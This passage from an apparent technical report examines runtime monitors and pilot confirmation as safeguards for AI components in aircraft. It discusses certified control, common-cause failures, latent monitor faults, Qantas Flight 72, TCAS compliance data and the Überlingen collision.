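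Some networks instead estimate how uncertain they are. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a landing network that estimates the aircraft's position and orientation from images of the runway. A network like this might give a position with a margin of plus or minus 5 metres, and the monitor could reject the estimate if the margin was too wide for a landing. Engineers can test whether the true position falls within the stated margins as often as it should, but the result is an average over the test images, and a network can still give a narrow margin around a wrong position when an image is unlike any of them.

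The confidence monitor in the taxiing demonstration has a limited role, which suits this kind of check. It helps determine when the aircraft may resume after an intervention. If it wrongly accepts an image, the aircraft may start moving too soon, but the other monitors can stop it again.

### Evidence that a simple program can check

Jackson and colleagues propose an approach for cars called certified control, in which the main controller sends the monitor a certificate. The certificate contains the proposed action, sensor readings that show the action is safe and, if needed, an interpretation of those readings. Each sensor digitally signs its readings, so the controller can choose which ones to submit but cannot forge any.

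The team's main example uses a laser scanner. Each reflection shows that nothing blocked the beam up to the point it came from. In snow, the controller leaves out the reflections that it attributes to snowflakes and submits the others. The monitor then checks that

- every point is at least one stopping distance away,
- the points extend across the whole lane, and
- the gaps between neighbouring points are small enough.

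If all three are true, no obstacle within the stopping distance can be both wider and taller than the gaps. The monitor does not need to be able to identify snow. If the controller misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and removes its reflections, the missing reflections leave a gap in the points and the monitor rejects the certificate.

Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted certificates when the road was clear behind the confetti. When the team made the controller ignore a cable, the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor's code was 32 lines long, compared with 2,162 for the controller, and the team proved by hand that it was correct. Such proofs take much more work for larger programs. The proof for an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines took 25 to 30 person-years.

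The guarantee covers only what the certificate describes. A tall, thin pole could fit between the points, and the monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. It also intervenes on a clear road if the controller fails to assemble a good certificate. The laser scanner still has to be trustworthy. A network that turns images directly into steering commands may be unable to provide evidence, since the approach assumes that the controller's decisions have a logical justification.

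The idea is less developed for cameras. Jackson and colleagues built two certificates for lane markings, one of which combined camera and laser data, and tested them on the model car, but they had not yet verified the monitors' code. A similar certificate might work for a runway. If a network locates the runway's four corners in an image, it outputs eight coordinates. The aircraft's position and orientation are only six unknowns, so a conventional program given the runway's dimensions can check whether a single position and orientation could produce all four corners. This check would catch many errors, but it could miss the error if the network located the corners of a taxiway with similar proportions instead.

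Certifying that the sky is clear is much harder. On a road, the laser's reflections off the ground or other objects beyond the stopping distance are evidence that the path is clear. In open air, a beam that meets nothing returns no reading. A camera image of apparently empty sky is no better as evidence, because the network may have missed a distant aircraft.

### What engineers can certify

Of the four kinds of check, only detecting unfamiliar images usually depends on learned components. The other three can use conventional software, but each misses different errors.

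| Check | Can engineers certify it conventionally? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensor | Yes | Anything that the second sensor cannot detect |
| Plausibility over time | Yes, though its limits may come from a statistical model | A steady or slowly growing error |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Usually not, because it relies on learned values or a second network | A wrong answer to a familiar-looking image |
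| Evidence supplied by the AI | Yes for the checking program, if the sensors are also trustworthy | Dangers that the certificate does not describe |

An independent sensor is the best choice where one exists, because it measures the danger directly. Plausibility rules are easy to add and worth having, but they cannot replace it. Certified control is the most promising of the four where the AI can point to something solid, such as a road surface or a runway. None of the four lets a certified monitor detect an aircraft that only the camera can pick up.

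### Camera-based traffic detection

PilotEye, a system from the Swiss company Daedalean and the avionics manufacturer Avidyne, uses a neural network to find other aircraft in camera images and alerts the pilot. It is meant to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position. The pilots' association AOPA gives the example of a glider descending silently across the pilot's path without ADS-B Out or FLARM, two common devices for broadcasting position.

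If the glider did broadcast its position, a conventional monitor could compare that position with the camera's result. Comparisons with other aircraft that do broadcast could show in flight that the camera is working, since the network ought to find most of those nearby, but they would not show that it can find the glider. Suppose the camera's images are 4,000 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees. At 3 kilometres, each pixel would cover about 80 centimetres. A glider with a 15-metre wingspan, seen head-on, would be about 19 pixels wide, but its body would be only about one pixel high.

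PilotEye avoids the problem by leaving all decisions to the pilot, who can look where the system points and dismiss a false alarm. If the system misses an aircraft, there is no alarm to check, but the pilot is no worse off than without the system unless it has made them look outside less often. Daedalean was aiming for Level C, the level normally required when a failure would be classed as major.

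Approval of PilotEye has taken longer than Daedalean expected. Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, and EASA was reviewing the system at the same time, according to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported that Daedalean expected approval by early 2025. In May of that year, the trade publication AIN (2025) reported that Daedalean had also applied to EASA for approval of a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista. AIN also reported that by June the authorities had completed two of their four audits and the expected approval date had moved to the end of 2025. PilotEye was still going through certification in October.

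EASA's estimate was slightly later. Guillaume Soudain, who manages its AI programme, said that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026 and that its safety would still be assessed in service, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected learned systems that warn of a runway overrun to be approved before traffic detection.

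It is unclear whether EASA or the FAA has approved a camera-based traffic detector since then. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, a report from EASA's 2026 AI conference, covers proposed rules and experimental cockpit systems but mentions no such approval.

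## Whether the monitor fails independently of the AI

A camera-based monitor, like the one that looked for the painted line in the taxiing demonstration, needs the same light as the network it supervises. If low sun hides the line, the network may steer off course just when the monitor cannot detect it. A monitor protects the aircraft much better if its failures have different causes from the network's. This independence also matters for certification, because developers want to use the monitor to justify less demanding work on the AI.

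### Credit for an independent part

Under ARP4754, a part must meet Level A if an error in it could cause a catastrophe by itself. If a catastrophe would require errors in two independent parts, developers can divide the assurance requirement between them.

| Severity | One part alone | Two independent parts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A and the other at C or above, or both at B |
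| Hazardous | B | One at B and the other at D or above, or both at C |

A part may need a higher level than the table gives if it could do serious harm without the other part failing.

For a function whose failure would be catastrophic, this allows a Level A monitor and a Level C AI component. ASTM's standard also puts the monitor at Level A but sets no level for the AI. Requiring Level C matters because a neural network cannot complete the DO-178C process even at that level, so it would need some other accepted form of evidence, however good its monitor was. EASA also does not let developers lower the level of one part of an AI component because of another part within it. Nagarajan and colleagues, drawing on earlier research on light-aircraft autopilots, say developers can still claim partial credit for assurance work already done on the unassured function.

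ARP4754 requires two kinds of independence. The AI and the monitor must have different requirements, so that one wrong requirement cannot defeat both, and they must be developed separately, so that the same mistake does not get into both designs. Without that independence, they count as one part, which would need Level A.

Aircraft brakes show how the credit works. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) cites an FAA example in which an electronic system normally controls the brakes because it performs better than the mechanical brakes, although it does not meet every requirement. The mechanical brakes serve only as a backup, but they count as the primary system for certification because they meet the requirements.

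### How much work the credit saves

Peterson and colleagues worked for three contractors, and NASA and the FAA jointly funded their study. They drew up two plans for certifying an electric air taxi, a concept aircraft from Uber that takes off and lands vertically. The baseline plan used the usual process for the flight-control software, including an automatic landing function. The alternative assigned a low assurance level to the automatic landing software and a high one to the monitor, the switch and a simpler controller. They then counted the activities in each plan.

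| Activities | Baseline | Runtime assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and system level | 110 | 110 |
| Software, under the rules for small aeroplanes | 880 | 848 |
| Software, where the rules demand higher confidence | 1,024 | 983 |

Runtime assurance reduced the software activities by only about 4 per cent. Peterson and colleagues expect a larger benefit when a company updates the automatic landing software, because the monitor would not need to be verified again. In one scenario, they estimated up to seven times fewer activities.

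However, these figures count tasks, not hours. Peterson and colleagues say that defining the monitor's boundaries will take substantial effort, and they recommend a further study to measure it. That effort could outweigh the benefit of having 32 fewer activities on the first approval. They also leave open how engineers should show that the boundaries are right for the aircraft.

The plan also depends on a highly trained pilot, who continues with the simpler controller when the monitor rejects the automatic landing software. Peterson and colleagues expect air-taxi companies to switch later to pilots with little training, who could not be relied on to do this. The automatic software might then need certification as the primary system, using data collected in the meantime.

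The comparison is of little use for estimating the savings for a neural network, because it depended on baseline software that could go through DO-178C. A network has no such baseline, so runtime assurance might be its only route to approval.

The study also does not test whether the monitor and the AI fail independently. Its design assumes that all data entering the protected system is trustworthy. The claim of equal safety depends on this assumption, because a monitor working from false data can approve a dangerous command.

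### What a shared cause does to the failure rate

Suppose an AI component issues an unsafe command once in 10,000 flight hours, and the monitor misses one in 100,000 of those commands. If the misses are unrelated to what made the AI fail, an unsafe command gets through once in a billion hours (10,000 × 100,000), which is the limit for a catastrophic failure.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of the AI's failures come from conditions that also disable the monitor. If λ is the rate of unsafe commands, m is the share that the monitor misses by chance, and β is the share with a common cause, then

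rate = λ[β + (1 − β)m] = 10⁻⁴ × [0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁵] ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The result is about one in a million hours, a thousand times worse. The table gives the rate for other values of β and the most severe grade of failure for which each rate would be acceptable.

| Share of AI failures that also disable the monitor | Dangerous commands that get through | Acceptable for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a billion hours | Catastrophic |
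| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in a billion hours | Hazardous |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 90 million hours | Hazardous |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million hours | Major |

Once common causes dominate, a better monitor hardly reduces the rate at which the AI and the monitor fail together. With a 1 per cent common-cause share, that rate would still be one in a million even if the monitor never missed anything by chance. To lower it further, designers would have to make the AI fail less often or remove the shared causes.

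These figures are only illustrative, since the authorities do not accept a failure rate for software errors, but they show why testing cannot settle whether the two parts are independent. To establish with 95 per cent confidence that the shared portion is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would need to see about 300,000 unsafe commands with no common-cause failure. At one unsafe command per 10,000 hours, that would take three billion hours, the same time needed to test for the airliner target directly.

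Engineers could instead feed 300,000 unsafe commands into a simulator and count how many the monitor misses. This would measure m but not β, because the commands would arrive without the fog, ice or power fault that might have caused them in flight. Engineers can simulate such conditions too, but only those they have thought of, so the case for independence has to rest mainly on the design.

### Conditions that affect both

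To make that case, engineers look for anything that the AI and the monitor have in common.

| Shared condition | How it can defeat both | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | A faulty altimeter gives both the same wrong height | A second sensor that works on a different principle |
| Icing | Ice blocks several identical airspeed probes at once | A speed estimate that does not use the probes |
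| Power supply | A voltage drop shuts down both computers | Separate supplies, and a recovery function that starts if the monitor stops |
| Clock | Both use positions that are several seconds old | Separate clocks, with a check on the age of the data |
| Processor or memory | The AI overwrites the monitor's data or takes its processing time | Separate computers, or strict partitions within one |
| Wrong assumption in a shared requirement | Both allow for a map error of 20 metres when the true error is 100 | Separately written requirements, and evidence for each assumption |

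Nagarajan and colleagues stress that designers must protect the monitor in particular from corruption by unassured data. But separate hardware does not protect against a wrong assumption, because both computers can correctly implement the same faulty requirement. ARP4754 calls for developers to state their assumptions and support them with data, but they can do this only for assumptions they know they are making.

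The systems in earlier sections differ widely in how independent their monitors are. Auto GCAS's monitor is largely independent of a human pilot, because a pilot's loss of consciousness does not affect the navigation system or the terrain map. If an AI flew by the same map, an error in the map could lead it towards a hill and also stop the monitor from detecting the danger. In the hybrid version of ACAS Xu, the networks learned from the same table that is used to check them, so the check cannot reveal a mistake in the table. NASA's centreline tracker has the least independent monitor, since many of the monitor's rules use the network's own estimate.

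Learned components may also share more causes of failure with their monitors than ordinary components do. A network is most likely to fail in conditions that were rare in its training data, such as heavy rain or glare, and many of these conditions also make sensors less accurate. A share of 1 per cent could be optimistic for a monitor that uses a camera, though nobody can tell without studying the particular system.

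### Failures that nobody notices

If the monitor stops working while the AI is behaving well, the flight continues normally. The failure is latent, meaning it has no visible effect until the monitor is needed. In the example, an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would need the monitor about once every three years, so a broken monitor could go unnoticed for years.

The risk depends on how often somebody tests it. If the monitor fails silently at a rate q and a test finds every such failure after T hours, the average chance that it is broken at any moment is roughly

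qT/2.

Suppose the monitor's failure rate, q, is one in a million per hour. If it is tested before every ten-hour flight, the average chance that it has already failed when it is needed is 1 in 200,000, half of its allowance of 1 in 100,000. If it is tested every 1,000 hours, the chance is 1 in 2,000. Dangerous commands would then get through about once in 20 million hours, even if the AI and the monitor had no shared causes of failure.

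Aircraft computers usually test themselves at startup and keep checking their memory and processors during flight. A monitor also needs a test of the whole takeover. On the ground, maintenance staff can feed the monitor a simulated unsafe state and confirm that the switch selects the recovery function and the controls move. If the simulated data bypasses the sensors, the sensors need a separate test.

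Tests at short intervals may not be enough for the most severe failures. American rules for large aeroplanes restrict designs in which a failure can stay hidden for more than one flight and leave the aircraft one further failure away from catastrophe. One condition is that the risk of catastrophe while the hidden failure is present must be no more than about one in 100,000 per hour. With a broken monitor, the AI in the example would cause a catastrophe once in 10,000 hours, which is ten times that limit.

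No schedule of tests will find a design error, since a monitor with a wrong threshold passes every test that uses the same threshold.

### Protection that acts when it should not

An unneeded intervention is often only a nuisance, but a sudden manoeuvre can injure people. If it could cause a few serious injuries, the unneeded intervention is classed as a hazardous failure and may happen at most about once in 10 million hours. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 360 billion checks in that time.

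Combining several sensors can reduce unneeded interventions, but it also changes how many dangers the monitor misses. Suppose the sensors fail independently, and each gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000 and misses one danger in 1,000.

| Sensors needed for a takeover | Hours with an unneeded intervention | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
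| Both of two | At most 1 in 100 million | 2 in 1,000 |
| Any two of three | At most 3 in 100 million | 3 in a million |

Requiring two out of three to agree keeps both kinds of error low, which is one reason airliners often carry three of an important sensor. The advantage disappears if two of the three fail together, or if the software that compares them has a flaw.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. It was cruising at 37,000 feet in clear weather when one of its three air data units began to send false values, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the investigation report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the crew received warnings that the aircraft was flying both too slowly and too fast.

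Two minutes after the first false values, the aircraft suddenly pitched down. The captain pulled back on his control stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost about 150 feet in that time and 690 feet in total before he returned it to its original altitude. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, less sharply, and lost 400 feet. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

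At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. In the first pitch-down, almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. More than 60 passengers were in their seats with their belts unfastened.

#### How the protection was triggered

The false data that mattered was the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls, so the flight-control computers pushed the nose down whenever they calculated a dangerously high angle.

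They normally used the average of the first two air data units and compared all three to detect errors. If one of the first two differed too much from the middle value, the computers ignored the new data and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. Airbus's simulations reproduced the first pitch-down with this sequence:

| Time | Angle from the faulty unit | What the computers did |
|---|---|---|
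| 0 seconds | Jumped to a false value | Kept using the last good value, 2.3° |
| Before 1 second | Returned to normal | Kept the unit in use, because they rejected a unit only after more than 1 second of error |
| 1.2 seconds | Jumped again, to 50.6° | Accepted the value without comparing it, and calculated an average of about 26° |

Two protective functions responded to the 26 degrees. One moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 4 degrees and the other by 6. While they were active, the captain's stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

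Each computer had a command channel and a monitoring channel, which separately calculated where the elevators should be. Both used the same false data and the same rule, so both calculated a pitch-down. The monitoring channel reported a fault only because the two channels had read the data at slightly different times, and by then the aircraft was already pitching down. Another computer took over the elevators and later commanded the second pitch-down because it followed the same rule.

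#### A correction that introduced a new flaw

The 1.2-second rule came from an attempt to solve a common-cause problem. On a test flight in December 1991, two angle-of-attack sensors on the same side of an A340 were temporarily wrong together. They outvoted the correct sensor on the other side, so the computers rejected it. Airbus redesigned the software that the A330 and A340 shared, and the new version contained the flaw.

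The safety assessment considered false data that would make the aircraft pitch down, and classed this failure as hazardous. It identified only one cause, two air data units giving wrong angles at the same time, and put the chance of that below one in a billion per hour. On Flight 72, wrong angles from a single unit made the aircraft pitch down.

In-service testing missed the problem as well. The same air data unit had sent false data on the same aircraft in September 2006, without affecting the flight path. It worked normally after a restart. Its built-in tests could not detect this type of error in the angle-of-attack data, because most of the false values were within the allowed range and the range check ran before the error arose.

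The ATSB knew of no other such pitch-down in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, and concluded that the rate was acceptable for a hazardous failure. But a single event leaves the true rate uncertain, and at 95 per cent confidence it could be as high as 1.7 in 10 million hours, slightly above the limit. Airbus redesigned the software again after the accident.

#### What the accident means for monitors of AI

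The A330's software did what its designers had specified, but the requirements contained a mistake that certification to Level 1, the highest level then available, had not prevented. The accident does not indicate how often a monitor for an AI would fail, because the software contained no machine learning and was not supervising an AI. It also does not show that protective functions do more harm than good.

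The same thing could happen with a monitor that has authority over the controls. False data could lead the monitor to replace the AI's commands with a violent recovery even though the AI was flying correctly. A more rigorously developed monitor would carry out the same recovery. Isolating the monitor from the AI's errors would not help either, because the AI would not have made any.

The computers read the angle 25 times a second, so a jump from 2.3 to 50.6 degrees between readings implies a change of about 1,200 degrees per second, which is implausible for an airliner in cruise. The ATSB notes that limiting how fast an input can change, or comparing it with the aircraft's pitch, could have prevented the flaw or reduced its effect. In a runtime-assurance system, the input manager would make these checks. But designers have to weigh each extra check against the complexity it adds, and Airbus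 had not identified a need for one.

Limits on the protective functions also kept the accident from being worse. Together, the functions could move the elevators by only about 10 degrees. One worked only at high speed with the landing gear and flaps retracted, and below 500 feet the other waited two seconds before acting. Designers of a monitor for an AI could add similar limits, but some recoveries cannot be delayed. In the dive at 100 metres per second, the aircraft would lose another 200 metres of height during a two-second delay to confirm the danger.

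## When a pilot must confirm the AI's output

On Qantas Flight 72, software pushed the nose down and the captain brought the aircraft back to its altitude. Cases like this are a reason to have a pilot, instead of a certified monitor, check what an AI component proposes. But a pilot who checks the AI is a safety mechanism too, and it works only if four premises hold:

1. The pilot has time to check the output.
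2. The pilot has information that does not come from the AI.
3. The pilot can tell a bad output from a good one.
4. The pilot is alert when a bad output arrives.

A pilot has one clear advantage over a monitor, which is the ability to recognise a danger that nobody anticipated.

### Approval, veto and disconnection

"Human confirmation" can describe several arrangements, which differ mainly in what the aircraft does if the pilot does nothing.

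| Arrangement | If the pilot does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The aircraft ignores the proposal | A crew accepts a new route before the autopilot flies it |
| Veto during action | The aircraft completes the action | An F-16 pilot can interrupt an automatic pull-up |
| Supervision with a disconnect | The system goes on acting | A pilot watches the autopilot and switches it off if it misbehaves |

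Hobbs and Li consider approval better suited to decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. They suggest supervision where a person may be too slow to approve every action.

A pilot may fail to respond because of workload, confusion or unconsciousness. If the system needs the pilot's approval to act, silence blocks good proposals as well as bad ones, whereas a system that acts unless vetoed will carry out both. The student who passed out over Arizona could not have approved the pull-up that saved him. The better arrangement therefore depends on whether a wrong action is more dangerous than inaction while the pilot decides.

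A disconnect also lets the crew leave the protection off by mistake. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined two weeks of airline flights in Europe's busiest airspace for EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation. On 696 of 122,068 flights (0.6 per cent), the collision-avoidance system TCAS was in a mode that shows other traffic but issues no resolution advisories. They counted only periods of at least five minutes above about 10,000 feet. They believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode, though technical faults could explain some cases.

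### The time budget for a climb

TCAS contains no machine learning, but it provides the best record of how pilots act on a computer's instructions within seconds. In its usual form, it requires the pilot's approval, because the aircraft does not follow an advisory until the pilot flies it.

Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an advisory to climb 25 seconds before it will be closest to another aircraft. TCAS assumes that the pilot starts to respond after 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. The aircraft then climbs at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. If T is the time until the closest approach, t is the pilot's delay, v is the climb rate and a is the acceleration, the height gained is

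height = v(T − t) − v²/(2a).

When *a* is about 8 feet per second squared, the last term is 39 feet, so the aircraft gains 25 × 20 − 39, or about 460 feet. If the pilot takes another ten seconds to decide, the aircraft gains 25 × 10 − 39, or about 210 feet.

The table also gives the result for an aircraft that is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when the advisory arrives.

| Delay before responding | Change in height, from level flight | Change in height, from a descent |
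|---|---|---|
| 1 second | +560 ft | +420 ft |
| 5 seconds | +460 ft | +220 ft |
| 10 seconds | +340 ft | −30 ft |
| 15 seconds | +210 ft | −280 ft |
| 20 seconds | +90 ft | −520 ft |

When TCAS tells a pilot to climb, each second of delay leaves an aircraft in level flight 25 feet lower when it passes the other aircraft. A descending aircraft generally ends up 50 feet lower, because it loses 25 feet in that second and has one second less to climb. After a 15-second delay, an aircraft passes the other one 280 feet below the altitude it had when the advisory arrived.

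Five seconds is enough for a trained reaction but not for much checking, and the advisory may change. In the European radar data, TCAS later strengthened, weakened or reversed 169 of the 1,176 first advisories that Michalski and Drozdowski analysed. Under a strict approval rule, the pilot would have to approve each change too. Reversals and increases are the most urgent changes, and the *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* gives the expected pilot response to them as 0.35 g instead of 0.25 g.

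### How pilots respond to real advisories

Michalski and Drozdowski's main data came from a year of radar recordings covering more than nine million flight hours. They checked each aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the advisory and judged the response in two ways. The strict method compared that speed with the one TCAS required. The other method allowed for a 5-second reaction and an acceleration of 0.25 g.

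| Response after 8 seconds | Strict method | With allowance for reaction and acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| None | Not counted separately | 9% |
| In the opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The strict figures drew most of the attention. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international pilots' and air traffic controllers' federations, IFALPA and IFATCA, repeated the 38 and 34 per cent figures and called the trend alarming. But the strict method is unfair to some pilots. If an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS commands a climb, a pilot who responds exactly as expected is still descending at about 550 feet per minute after 8 seconds, and the strict method counts this as the opposite response. The airlines' association IATA planned to use the fairer method in its own monitoring from 2025.

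Even by that method, nearly half the responses were wrong in some way. Results for climb advisories were worse, as only 30 per cent of pilots followed them correctly and 24 per cent did not respond. Of the 22 pilots who received a climb advisory in level flight, as in the time-budget example, 2 followed it and 15 did not respond. These samples are small, but none of the 16 pilots who received a TCAS advisory to descend from level flight followed it correctly.

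Slow reactions do not seem to explain most of the missing responses. Of the 35 pilots who had not responded to a climb advisory after 8 seconds, 20 had still not responded after 12 seconds and two were moving the wrong way. For the other 13, the advisory had ended by then. The pilots may not have noticed the advisory, or they may have decided not to follow it.

#### Whether the pilots had good reasons

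Some of these pilots may have been right to do nothing. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) reports that American crews may disregard an advisory if they can clearly see the other aircraft and keep away from it, or if they believe that following the advisory would be dangerous. The paper cites an analysis in which 51 per cent of American advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude, and another 12 per cent came during approaches to parallel runways.

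In the European data, pilots did not follow advisories more often at high altitude, where aircraft approach each other faster and are harder to spot. Above 29,000 feet, the strict method counted 14 per cent of responses to climb advisories as correct and 72 per cent as too weak. Michalski and Drozdowski conclude that the data contradicts the usual explanation, which is that pilots who ignore advisories mostly do so because they can see the other aircraft. They did not investigate the pilots' reasons.

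Leaving out excessive responses, there were 20 climb advisories in encounters where the aircraft passed within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally of each other. By the strict method, one pilot responded correctly and passed the other aircraft with a vertical gap of 643 feet. The gap averaged 331 feet for the 11 pilots whose response was too weak and 268 feet for the eight who went the opposite way. The smallest gap was 24 feet. The sample leaves out pilots whose correct response produced a gap of more than 1,000 feet, so it doesn't show that only one pilot in 20 responds correctly in a dangerous encounter. But it seems unlikely that all 19 of the others had a good reason for not responding correctly.

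Jet transports nevertheless have only about one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours, according to Kuchar and Drumm (2007) in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*. Air traffic control resolves most conflicts before TCAS has to act, and IATA's *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material* describes TCAS as a last resort. Poor pilot responses therefore seldom lead to a crash. An AI component with no other protection around it would depend much more on the pilot.

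Safety studies can easily overestimate how reliably pilots respond. Londner and Moss used about 81,000 American encounters to model how a pilot's chance of responding varies with the situation. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached just 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. Using this model in simulations of dangerous encounters, they found that the standard assumptions about pilots may underestimate the risk of collision. A developer who assumes that a pilot will always catch an AI's mistake could make the same error.

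Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, put airline pilots in a simulator with busy traffic arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth and asked them to use their best judgement. On average, the pilots complied for 96.6 per cent of an advisory's duration, but they complied fully in only 68 per cent of the runs. A training programme appeared to help, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

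### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that the advisory was to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew continued down. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory and descended. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people.

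An independent source of information helps only if the pilot knows when to believe it. The Tupolev's crew had a source independent of TCAS, as the second premise requires, and more time than in the 25-second example. But that source, the controller, made matters worse, because the controller did not know what TCAS had advised and the crew could not tell which instruction to trust.

Rejecting the advisory also left the Tupolev worse off than having no advisory. TCAS units on two aircraft coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. If one crew refuses, the other may fly towards it. It is not unusual for both aircraft to receive an advisory, which happened in 172 of the 1,084 European encounters. A pilot who must approve an AI's manoeuvre may likewise have to consider what another aircraft has already started to do.

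In response to the Überlingen accident, international rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller instructs them to do something else. This gives pilots less discretion, whereas requiring them to check and approve each output would give them more. The advisory at Überlingen was correct, and the rule makes sense because TCAS is more reliable than a controller in the last half-minute before a collision. That reasoning does not cover every computer, so developers of a learned system would have to show that it deserves the same priority.

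### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

Airbus went further and let the autopilot respond to the advisory. 50skyshades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist* reports that the company put this function on the A380 and A350 partly out of concern that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. The pilot no longer has to start the manoeuvre but can still veto it by disconnecting the autopilot. If the autopilot starts one second after the advisory, an aircraft in level flight gains about 100 feet more in the 25-second example than with the standard 5-second response.

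In Pritchett and Fleming's experiments, automatic responses increased the share of runs with full compliance but greatly reduced compliance with crossing climbs, in which the aircraft has to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Some pilots may have overridden the autopilot because such a climb can look like a collision course on the traffic display. They may also have had little practice, since pilots train for crossing manoeuvres only about 30 per cent of the time, according to the *TCAS RA Survey*.

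An automatic response solves most of the timing problem, but the pilot must still recognise when a manoeuvre that looks wrong is correct. This could be harder with a neural network, because nobody designed its manoeuvres to resemble a pilot's.

### When confirmation does more harm than good

A pilot who can reject an AI's output will sometimes reject a good one. Let e be the share of outputs that are bad, h the share of bad outputs that the pilot rejects, and f the share of good outputs that the pilot rejects. If B is the average harm from carrying out a bad output and G is the average harm from blocking a good one, approval reduces the total harm only if

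e·h·B > (1 − e)·f·G.

Suppose an AI gives one bad advisory in every 1,000, and the pilot catches 80 per cent of the bad ones. The pilot also fails to carry out 10 per cent of the good ones, roughly the share of European pilots who did not respond or went the wrong way. In 100,000 advisories, the pilot would catch 80 of the 100 bad ones but fail to carry out 9,990 of the 99,900 good ones. If following a bad advisory and failing to carry out a good one do equal harm, requiring the pilot's approval helps only if the pilot fails to carry out fewer than about one good advisory in 1,250.

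The same pilot would be very useful with a less reliable AI. If one advisory in five were bad, the pilot would stop 16,000 bad ones and 8,000 good ones, but nobody would approve such an AI for collision avoidance. As the AI becomes more reliable, a larger share of the pilot's rejections are mistakes.

Whether pilot approval is worthwhile depends partly on how much time the crew has to reverse a wrong rejection. If a crew wrongly rejects a suggestion about where to divert, they can reconsider it a minute later with very little lost, so requiring approval can be worthwhile even if the AI is seldom wrong. A crew that wrongly rejects an advisory 25 seconds before a possible collision may not have time to reconsider.

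The formula also assumes that h stays the same whatever caused the AI's error. If the pilot sees traffic only on a display that uses the same false position as the AI, h could be close to zero for errors caused by that position. At night or in cloud, the display may be the pilot's only view of the traffic.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in settings such as aviation, this bias has led people to overlook problems that an automated system did not report and to act on wrong advice. Those findings come from systems without AI, but the report also cites evidence from AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

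The evidence for automation bias is weaker when experts do their own work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments on AI that explains its advice, and counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts worked on tasks from their own field, three studies found much weaker evidence of the bias and four found none. Pilots are trained and have a stake in the result, so they would probably accept bad advice less readily than the online workers did.

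An experiment on this question should record what people would have decided without the AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes one that compares cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants classify an aircraft in each of ten scenarios. After each first answer, all but a control group see a recommendation attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and participants can then keep or change their answer. The recommendation may be right or wrong, and it is given with high or low confidence. Because participants first answer without advice, the researchers can see when bad advice turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

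The same order could help in a cockpit. If a crew chose a diversion airport before they saw the AI's suggestion, a disagreement would prompt them to look again. In the 25-second climb, however, the aircraft would gain 25 feet less height for each second they spent forming their own opinion.

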